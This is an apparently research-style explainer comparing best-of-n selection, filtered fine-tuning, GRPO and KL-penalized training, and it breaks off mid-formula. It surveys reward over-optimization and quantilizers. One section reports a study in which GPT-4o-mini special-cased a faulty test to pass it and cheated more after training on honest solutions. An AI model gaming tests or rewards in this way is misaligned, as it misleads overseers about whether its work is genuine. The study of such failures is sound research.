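Developers often repeat the cycle of sampling, selecting and training. One round of best-of-n replaces F, the probability that a sample scores no higher than a given response, with Fⁿ. If training reproduces this distribution exactly, a second round replaces Fⁿ with (Fⁿ)ⁿ, and k rounds give F raised to the power nᵏ, which is the distribution from a single round of best-of-nᵏ.

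| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | KL formula (nats) | Total draws per training example kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 8 |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 12 |
| 5 | Best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 20 |
| 10 | Best-of-1,048,576 | 12.86 | 40 |

In the running example, the probability of D rises from 5% to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. Repeated tilting compounds more slowly. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(reward/β), so k rounds are equivalent to a single tilt with coefficient β/k.

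Repeating a pure pass/fail filter has no effect once fine-tuning has exactly reproduced the filtered distribution, because every response already passes. If repeated filtering keeps improving a real model, it must be that the earlier rounds did not fully match that distribution or that the gains come from generalizing to other prompts.

Perfect refitting is a strong assumption for ten rounds of best-of-4. In the first round, best-of-4 should make the top millionth of base responses about four times as probable, but a training set of 1,000 winners has only a 0.4% chance of containing any of them. The network would have to infer the right increase from lower-scoring responses. Ten rounds, with forty draws per training example in total, can therefore match best-of-n with a million draws only if the network generalizes correctly to responses it has almost never seen.

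### From STaR to RAFT

The best-known early version for language models is STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022). Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. The model writes one chain of reasoning per problem, always choosing the most probable token, and STaR keeps the reasoning if the answer is correct. For difficult problems, the prompt includes the correct answer and the model writes reasoning to reach it. Each round retrains the original model on the new set. Reasoning written with the answer in the prompt comes from a different distribution, so these examples do not follow the filtered distribution for the original prompt.

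Several variants appeared in 2023. Yuan and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and fine-tuned once on the correct ones, and Meta used rejection-sampling fine-tuning for Llama 2. RAFT, by Dong and colleagues, repeatedly scores a batch of responses, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the current model on them. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes ReST as weighting the loss by reward instead of discarding low-scoring responses. Its successor, ReST-EM, samples from the latest model but restarts training from the original base model each round, though the starting point would make no difference if the fit were perfect.

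### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several methods from 2024 train a model to produce output similar to best-of-n's in a single draw. The simplest is to fine-tune on the highest-scoring draw from each set of n, which minimizes forward KL to the best-of-n distribution but discards the other n − 1 draws.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, combines this loss with one that compares the best and worst draws. In the continuous case, the log-weight of best-of-n is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the best draw and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average gap between their log-weights should therefore be

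(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This gap is 5.5 nats for n = 4 and about 18.2 for n = 8. The second loss penalizes departures from it, so the number of draws sets the strength of the optimization and the developer does not choose a separate β. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, BoNBoN achieved high win rates with little effect on aspects of the text that the reward did not target.

Variational best-of-n minimizes reverse KL to the same target. Because best-of-n tilts the base distribution by log rank, this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of (n − 1) ln u and a KL coefficient of 1, where u is the response's rank. Training requires estimating u by comparing each response with base samples. BOND minimizes a mixture of forward and reverse KL. It also repeatedly imitates best-of-n with a small n, relative to a reference model that is updated during training, so that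 the effects of selection compound.

All three methods have the same optimum, the best-of-n distribution, so the direction of the KL divergence matters only when a trained model does not match that distribution exactly.

### The October 2026 comparison

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same prompts and verifier for both. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers in several steps and give one number, such as a count or a median, which a program can check exactly.

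Training used three sets of prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved at least six times in eight attempts. The mixed set had 100 problems of varying difficulty. The curated set had the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved between one and seven times in eight. GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples with identical rewards, so it automatically ignores problems when all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. Curation applied a similar filter to the fine-tuning data.

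For fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per prompt from the base model before training, then trained for several passes on the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps without a KL penalty. At each step, it sampled eight responses to each of eight prompts from the current model. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods sampled 19,200 responses in total. Fine-tuning used the best of nine hyperparameter settings for each prompt set, while GRPO used one recipe from earlier work. Each combination of method and prompt set had three training runs.

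The "most probable" column gives accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks the most probable token. The "sampled" column gives accuracy on the same problems when the model samples at random. The last column covers 100 of these problems and gives the share that the model solved at least once in 64 random attempts.

| Model | Most probable | Sampled | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
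| Base | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuning, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds of fine-tuning, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

On the main measure, GRPO led fine-tuning by 8.4 percentage points with easy prompts, 9.2 with mixed prompts and 10.9 with curated prompts. Most of its gain with mixed and curated prompts came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of these, the fine-tuned models solved 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models solved 41% to 58%. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that curation would let fine-tuning close most of the gap with GRPO. Instead, fine-tuning on the curated set scored 2.7 points lower than fine-tuning on the full mixed set.

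A single round of fine-tuning improved the accuracy of random samples but hardly changed accuracy under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. The improvement may be largely due to format, because a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, correct or not, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, higher than any of the fine-tuned models. The control run's greedy accuracy fell to 63.7%, so format cannot explain GRPO's lead in greedy accuracy, the main measure. A random reward lowered greedy accuracy to 47.7%.

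Chaudhry tested the effect of fresher samples by running three rounds of fine-tuning on the curated prompts, drawing each new batch from the latest model. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The estimate is rough because the repeated version also trained on more samples, and re-evaluating the same model on another machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

Coverage was essentially unchanged. The GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7% of the 100 problems in 64 attempts, which is within the sampling uncertainty of the base model's 98.0%. GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but someone who can draw 64 samples and check them with the verifier would do about as well with the base model.

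The size of GRPO's lead also depends on response length, because GRPO produced longer responses and those that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. On the main test, GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points if all its cut-off responses are counted as wrong and all of fine-tuning's cut-off responses are counted as right. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses, which is too many for a firm conclusion.

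Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training, but it used unequal sampling budgets, with 14,016 responses for fine-tuning and 19,200 for GRPO. The easy and mixed comparisons had equal budgets, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. The extra samples are unlikely to explain GRPO's lead, because the gap was similar in all three comparisons. One weakness of the fine-tuning recipe was that it kept every correct response without balancing the prompts, and only 595 of the 7,961 responses in the mixed set came from hard problems. GRPO beat this recipe on one model and one synthetic task, but the experiment didn't test a better version of filtered fine-tuning.

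### Why other experiments found near parity

Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller gap on mathematics problems. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 52.3% with RAFT, 56.1% with an improved version, RAFT++, and 56.3% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO. RAFT++ trains only on correct responses, but it corrects for small differences between the model that produced a batch and the model being updated, and it limits the size of each update.

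RAFT++ and GRPO both drew new responses from the current model at every iteration, using problems from a pool of about 860,000. Chaudhry's fine-tuning made several passes over responses that the base model had written to at most 100 problems. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that fresh samples, more varied prompts or both account for much of GRPO's lead in Chaudhry's experiment. Running RAFT++ on the counting task, with new samples at every step, would separate these explanations.

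Samineni and colleagues make the stronger claim that GRPO with a verifier is essentially filtered fine-tuning. The reward arrives only at the end of a response and GRPO spreads it evenly over the tokens, so GRPO raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. The fine-tuning method they tested that most closely matches GRPO also does both, and on GSM8K it scored 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 91.5% against 92.1% with Qwen3-8B.

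This parity is unsurprising, because fresh samples and explicit penalties for failures already make the method nearly the same as GRPO. The version that trains only on correct responses is closer to ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it doesn't always match GRPO even with fresh samples. On GSM8K, it trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points across four small models. Results varied more on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on correct responses alone scored 44.0% against GRPO's 37.7% with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 53.6% against 71.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Adding the failures raised the larger model's score to 65.9%.

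### What failed and fresh samples add

Raising the log-probability of passing responses gives the same expected gradient as lowering that of failing ones, provided that each sample gets the same weight. This is because ∇ln q(y) averages to zero over all the model's samples. With finite samples, the two methods differ in how much they change the relative probabilities of correct answers.

Suppose the model in the four-response example, where C and D pass, has one adjustable score per response that determines its probability. A small step toward a sampled C raises the log-odds of C over D by 0.90 times the step size, and a step toward a sampled D lowers them by 1.10 times the step size. A step away from a sampled A or B raises them by 0.10 times the step size. Averaged over draws, successes and failures each raise the log-odds by 0.08 times the step size, but individual successes change them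 by much larger amounts than individual failures, and in both directions.

This may help explain what Xiong and colleagues observed. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell sharply. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Loosening the limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability kept the entropy higher and improved results late in training. A 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which Chaudhry cites, also found that reinforcing only correct responses improved accuracy on single attempts but reduced coverage with many attempts. In that study, penalizing only failures often matched GRPO.

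Failures are less useful when there is no success to compare them with. Xiong and colleagues tested a simple policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing and −1 for failing, and found that removing prompts on which every response failed produced the largest improvement. On such a prompt, training lowers the probability of the model's responses, which may make other wrong answers more likely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over the simpler algorithm is that it ignores these prompts. But subtracting each prompt's average reward also stops these prompts from contributing, and that change alone did not improve the results, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

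Penalizing failures cannot fully replace training on successes. Samineni and colleagues found that training only on failures worked about as well as GRPO on GSM8K for the two Qwen models they tested, but it scored zero on Countdown.

Fresh samples also let the training set change as the model improves. A problem that the base model solved once in 100 attempts contributes few correct responses to a fixed set, but it contributes many more to fresh samples once the model solves it half the time. Problems that the model always solves drop out of GRPO's updates because all their responses get the same reward. In Chaudhry's mixed set, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, so the remaining updates came from problems that produced both successes and failures.

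### Learning to generate or learning to choose

Fine-tuning can also compete with best-of-n when the developer has to learn the reward from data. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a simplified problem in which a model must continue a string of bits with T more bits. For fine-tuning, the developer trains a next-bit predictor on correct continuations. For best-of-n, the developer collects samples from the base model with pass-or-fail labels, trains a reward model on them and uses it to choose among new base-model samples. Both methods use the same family of functions, and the base model's chance of being correct is at least some fixed value on every prompt.

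If the family contains the rule that generates the correct continuations and the training data follow that rule exactly, fine-tuning has the better guarantee. With m training examples, its error shrinks at least as fast as (ln T)/m. When only the last bit counts, best-of-n's error can grow in proportion to T, because the reward model must learn to predict the result of T steps from the prompt. When the whole continuation must be correct, both errors depend only logarithmically on T.

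Fine-tuning can fail completely if the family of predictors does not contain the rule to be learned. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which some predictor in the family always gets the last bit right, yet fine-tuning produces one that always gets it wrong. During training, the predictor conditions on correct earlier bits, but in use it conditions on its own, which may be wrong. The loss also weights every bit equally, although only the last one matters. Best-of-n avoids this failure in their analysis, though its accuracy is limited by how well the best reward model in the family can evaluate base samples.

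Somerstep and colleagues also consider training data that reach the right final bit through different steps from the rule's. Fine-tuning on such data can be no better than guessing until the number of examples is proportional to T, while the guarantee for best-of-n does not get worse as T grows. Of their cases, this is the closest to training on a model's own correct samples, which may reach the right answer through unnecessary or mistaken steps. The researchers constructed these failures as worst cases, so the results don't establish how often fine-tuning fails. They expect it to do better as networks become more expressive.

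### When the prompt changes

Every equivalence so far concerns the prompts in the training set. On other prompts, the network's behavior depends on what it learned from the selected responses, which may include more than the property the filter checked. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) showed this with a training set that contained no cheating.

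The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as cheating. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers then selected honest solutions from ten attempts per problem, used another language model to help remove any remaining cheats, and inspected the data by hand. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 honest solutions and the reasoning that preceded them, without the system prompt.

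The trained model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the same solutions with the system prompt left in, cheating fell. The increase therefore came from training on the responses with a different prompt from the one that produced them.

In terms of reweighting, the training target was the distribution of honest responses under the cheating prompt, paired with the neutral prompt. A model that matched this target would never cheat, so the forward KL argument does not predict the result. The model must have learned some features of the responses better than others. Although the final solutions were honest, half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong.

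The researchers attribute the increase largely to this reasoning. For example, suppose training raises the share of responses that dwell on the tests from 10% to 50%, and lowers the rate of cheating among them from 60% to 40%. The overall rate of cheating would rise from 6% to 20%, even though responses that dwell on the tests would cheat less often than before. A filter would have discarded every cheating response, whatever reasoning preceded it.

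Results on other models fit this account. Training on the same GPT-4o-mini solutions without the system prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. For such models, examples of honest endings may matter more than additional reasoning about tests. In every model, training without the system prompt still led to more cheating than training with it. The researchers did not run the most direct test of their explanation, which would be to train on the solutions without the reasoning. They studied only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

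## Selecting and training with a flawed reward

In the coding experiment, the filter made no mistakes, yet the trained model still cheated more often. Most rewards contain mistakes. A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, and it may score some responses far higher than people would. Selection and training both favour high scores, so they also favour responses whose scores are too high. With enough selection or training, the responses can get worse while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

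### The 2022 curves

Studying over-optimization requires the true reward, but collecting enough human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They ranked 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these rankings, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

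Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

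Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's KL grows with ln n. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting the reward, which is another reason not to compare methods by KL. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

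Most of these training runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL, as expected from the optimality of the tilted distribution, but it did not raise the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline if true rewards are also normally distributed. When the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward on average, however high the score. Errors with a different distribution could cause a decline, but Gao and colleagues mainly blame errors that get worse as optimization moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so for answers much longer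 than any it was trained on.

### More data and a larger KL budget

The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length did not remove the over-optimization.

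Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no method can raise the mean true reward by more than

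σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Mroueh proved the limit from K. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so the best any method can do is find the highest of about 2pM normal draws. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37% and raises the KL budget that the data can support from about 7 to 13 nats.

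Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and ln M explained 99.0%, which was not a significant difference. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. They got similar results when they reweighted base samples by exp(reward/β), but they did not train any policies.

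Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the model, if the proxy gives each response its expected reward given the data, the policy's mean proxy reward equals its mean true reward, so a larger KL budget never lowers the mean true reward. The true reward falls only if the proxy is overconfident about responses on which it has little data.

### One faulty score

An extreme case described by the researcher Lawrence Chan shows how differently the same reward error can affect best-of-n and KL-penalized training. Chan was commenting on a post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. Buck had suggested that a KL penalty generally causes no worse problems than best-of-n, and Chan agreed, provided that the reward has no huge upward errors.

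Chan imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one faulty sentence with a reward of 100,000. Suppose the base model produces all of them equally often. Best-of-100 returns the faulty sentence only if it is among the 100 draws, which happens about once in 10,000 runs. The ordinary sentences it returns have a mean reward of 99, compared with 50 for ordinary sentences drawn at random.

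With a KL penalty, the faulty sentence has a probability of one half at β ≈ 7,235, where exp(100,000/β) equals the sum of exp(reward/β) over the million ordinary sentences. Such a large β makes the best ordinary sentence only 1.4% more probable than the worst, so the mean score of the ordinary outputs rises by only 0.12.

| Policy | KL from base (nats) | Chance of the faulty sentence | Mean score of ordinary outputs |
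|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 in a million | 50 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 4.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 21,700 | 0.0004 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.04 |
| KL penalty, β = 7,690 | 3.6 | 31% | 50.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 7,235 | 6.2 | 50% | 50.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 5,000 | 13.8 | 99.8% | 50.2 |

The results differ because best-of-n cannot give any response a weight above n, while the tilted distribution's weights grow exponentially with the score. At β = 7,235, the tilt gives the faulty sentence a weight of 500,000. If rewards are bounded, the tilt's weights cannot exceed exp(reward range/β), but in this example that limit is too high to offer real protection.

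The tilted distribution is still optimal for the stated objective. At 3.6 nats its mean reward is about 31,000, compared with 109 for best-of-100. The faulty score counts as real reward in that objective, so maximizing the objective favours the sentence the developer would most like to avoid.

Capping rewards at 100 removes the difference. With this cap and β = 1, the faulty sentence has a weight of 100, the same as under best-of-100, and the ordinary outputs again have a mean score of 99. This only works if the developer knows the highest score a genuine output can get. Training might also never draw the faulty sentence, since a run that samples 20,000 responses from a model close to the base model has only a 2% chance of doing so. If training does draw it, the reward strongly reinforces it.

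### Weight caps and quantilizers

A cap on weights limits the policy's average harm no matter how the reward goes wrong. Suppose every response does some amount of harm, possibly zero, and the average over base samples is h. If no weight exceeds n, the policy's average harm is at most n × h, even if the developer doesn't know which responses are harmful.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this idea to design an AI agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Every action it can take has a weight of 1/q, so it multiplies average harm by at most 1/q. With q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches always taking the highest-scoring action. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that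 maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

For language models, a quantilizer is the filter that accepts only the top fraction q of base samples. When q = 1/n, it has the same weight cap as best-of-n.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If 1% of base responses are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might return only disastrous responses. The caps also multiply when selection is repeated. Ten rounds of best-of-4, with perfect retraining after each round, are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576, which would return Chan's faulty sentence 65% of the time. An agent that chooses 20 actions in a row, each from its top 10%, could make some sequences of actions 10²⁰ times as probable as they are under the base distribution.

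A KL budget protects much less against rare disasters than best-of-n does. If an event has probability s under the base model, a policy within K nats of that model can raise it to roughly (K + ln 2)/ln(1/s). At 3.6 nats, an event with a base probability of one in a million can reach 31%. An event with a base probability of one in a trillion can still reach 16%, so making the event a million times rarer only halves the bound. Under best-of-100, the one-in-a-trillion event would have a probability of at most one in ten billion.

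### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward under the base model is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

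The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the mean reward. Suppose the base probability of exceeding t is 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the policy raises this probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The mean reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential, so that the base probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the same change requires a KL divergence of almost 10 nats, and a larger t does not reduce it.

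Suppose the reward is true utility plus an error, and that the error makes the reward heavy-tailed while utility is light-tailed. Then there are policies whose mean reward grows without limit even as their KL divergence from the base distribution approaches zero, while their mean utility can rise no higher than its base level in that limit. This holds even if the error is not independent of utility. However, the result shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that which policy training finds depends on the training process.

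They also give conditions under which a KL penalty works. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, utility has no upper limit, and the tilted distribution exists at every β (which rules out exponential tails), then the mean utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The weight exp((utility + error)/β) is the product of a factor for utility and a factor for error, so when the two are independent, utility gets the same tilt as it would with a perfect reward.

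Filters can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues prove that if an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility, conditioning on ever higher rewards brings mean utility back to its base level. This happens because almost every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of its error. A weight cap limits the damage at a fixed n or q but does not make stronger selection safe.

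Even when the error has light tails, selecting for high reward can fail to raise mean utility if the error depends on utility. In one counterexample, utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normally distributed with variance 4 for responses with utility between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but a high enough reward threshold selects almost entirely mediocre responses, and mean utility returns to 0.

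To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model. The rewards were approximately normal. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that returned the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base model, but its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is reassuring for that model, though a better search might find higher rewards. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization with similar models. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors and utility are not independent.

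### When more draws make best-of-n worse

The weight cap also limits how much reward model errors can affect best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's accuracy by its root-mean-square error ε over base samples. Since no weight exceeds n, the mean squared error over best-of-n's outputs is at most n × ε², and their average error is at most ε√n. The actual error can be close to this bound. If a reward model overrates 1% of responses by 0.1 and is otherwise exact, ε is 0.01 and the bound for best-of-100 is 0.1. If those responses also score highest, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, for an average error of about 0.063.

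With too few draws, on the other hand, best-of-n may miss the good responses. Huang and colleagues compare it with any policy one might hope to match, and call that policy's average weight over its own samples C. If rewards lie between 0 and R, best-of-n falls short of the policy's mean true reward by at most about

R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + ε√n

up to constant factors, once n is large enough. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second increases. As a rough illustration, take R = C = 1 and ε = 0.001, and ignore the logarithm and constants. The sum is smallest at n of about 160, where it is 0.019, and by n = 10,000 it has risen to 0.10. The best n depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know and which vary from prompt to prompt.

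Even with the best n, the shortfall in the worst case scales with ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than ε, and Huang and colleagues describe one that achieves this rate. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the weights. The optimal weights are then

weight = max( 0, (reward − λ)/β )

where λ makes them average 1. This penalty is well suited to the problem because a policy's average error is at most ε times the square root of its mean squared weight. The weights grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, so classical rejection sampling needs a number of draws roughly proportional to R/β. For a fixed β, the method's guarantee does not get worse as the number of draws increases.

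In Chan's example, the chi-squared penalty gives the faulty sentence a probability of one half at β ≈ 0.2. The ordinary outputs then have a mean score of 98.5, compared with 50.1 under a KL penalty. But reducing the faulty sentence's probability to 1 in 10,000 requires β ≈ 1,010, which lowers the mean ordinary score to 50.8. Best-of-100 has a mean ordinary score of 99.0 at that same probability, because its weights depend only on rank.

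Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and science questions. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 made the small model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate than the base model on GSM8K, while the new method made it 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-8,192 and 12.4% for the new method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because they tuned its β but kept n at 8,192.

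They suggest that the differences are small because of the pass-or-fail tasks. The best policy on such a task is the filtered model, which gives every passing response the same weight. When the target has no unusually large weights, a well-chosen n makes best-of-n optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

### A different measure of success

Adam Block, a co-author of that work, reconsidered its conclusion with Ved Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They found that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate when n is well chosen, even if rewards are not pass-or-fail. They measure a reward model's error by how often it ranks two samples from the base model differently from the true reward. The cases where best-of-n does poorly on mean reward depend on rare responses with very high true rewards, which barely affect the win rate.

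In Chan's example, the reward model looks useless when judged by root-mean-square error but almost perfect when judged by how often it misranks pairs. If the faulty sentence is really worthless, the root-mean-square error is 100, as large as the whole range of ordinary scores. But the reward misranks a pair only if the pair includes the faulty sentence, which happens about twice in a million comparisons. The misranking rate is more informative for best-of-n, which uses only ranks, while the root-mean-square error gives a better warning for KL-penalized training.

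Best-of-n still gets worse at large n under the new measure, because its weight cap allows disagreements to become up to n times as common. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M. As N grows, this approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M, so extra draws make the selection more precise without raising the cap. Choosing M well still requires some knowledge of how often the reward is wrong. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers can tune n.

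Another approach is the soft version of best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues and Verdun and colleagues studied in two 2025 papers. It often picks a draw that scores below the highest, which can help when the highest-scoring draws are only slightly overrated, but it does little about extreme errors. With n = 100 and β = 10 in Chan's example, the mean ordinary score falls from 99 to about 90, but the faulty sentence still appears once in 10,000 times because the method almost always picks it when it is among the draws. Sriraman and Block conclude that, apart from the chi-squared method, none of the earlier softened or regularized variants they reviewed has a substantially better guarantee than best-of-n.

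## The truth-and-persuasion model: does training break correlations that filtering keeps?

A cap on weights limits how far selection can favour a bad response. Some researchers think selection also has the advantage of preserving the link between what raters reward and what they want. This question came up in December 2022 in the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shlegeris had written that such training seems no worse than prompting or filtering for making a model useful.

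### The argument and the reply

The commenter davidad objected that reinforcement learning breaks correlations a model has learned from text, while filtering finished responses preserves them. A model that has learned to predict text reproduces some of the text's correlations, so its answers that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and consistent with other facts. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know", and reinforcement learning breaks the correlations by pushing the model towards whatever raters reward. Because filtering keeps the correlations, davidad argued, a response that passes is more likely to have the quality the raters were looking for.

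Shlegeris agreed with the first two steps but was unsure about the others. With a KL penalty, the optimum of training is the tilted distribution, which is also a reweighting of base samples. Shlegeris later clarified that filtering and KL-penalized training do not give the same policy, but claimed that nobody can say which does worse at a given reward without further assumptions about how raters' scores and true quality vary together.

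Let m(s) be the mean true quality of base responses with score s. If a method's weights depend only on the score, it leaves the mix of responses at each score unchanged, so the mean true quality of its output is the average of m(s) over the scores it produces. Best-of-n and the tilted distribution share the same m and differ only in how often they produce each score.

Equal mean scores imply equal mean quality when m is a straight line, but when m is curved, mean quality also depends on the spread of scores. Chan's faulty sentence is an extreme case. In a milder case, scores are normally distributed and quality rises and then falls with the score along a parabola. Tilting then keeps the base model's spread of scores while best-of-n narrows it, so the tilted distribution has slightly lower mean quality at the same mean score.

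davidad answered that gradient descent might collapse onto a few answers before the KL penalty had any effect. Lawrence Chan replied that the developer should then increase the penalty. Dymetman's 27-sequence model later did collapse at small β, so the worry is reasonable, but it concerns models that miss the tilted distribution.

### A model with three parts

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which training does worse than filtering. A model contains one part that tries to be both true and persuasive, one that tries only to be true, and one that tries only to be persuasive. For each response, the parts produce independent, normally distributed amounts X₁, X₂ and X₃, with means μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ and standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃. The model mixes them in shares a, b and c, which add up to 1. The response's truth T and persuasiveness P are

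T = aX₁ + bX₂

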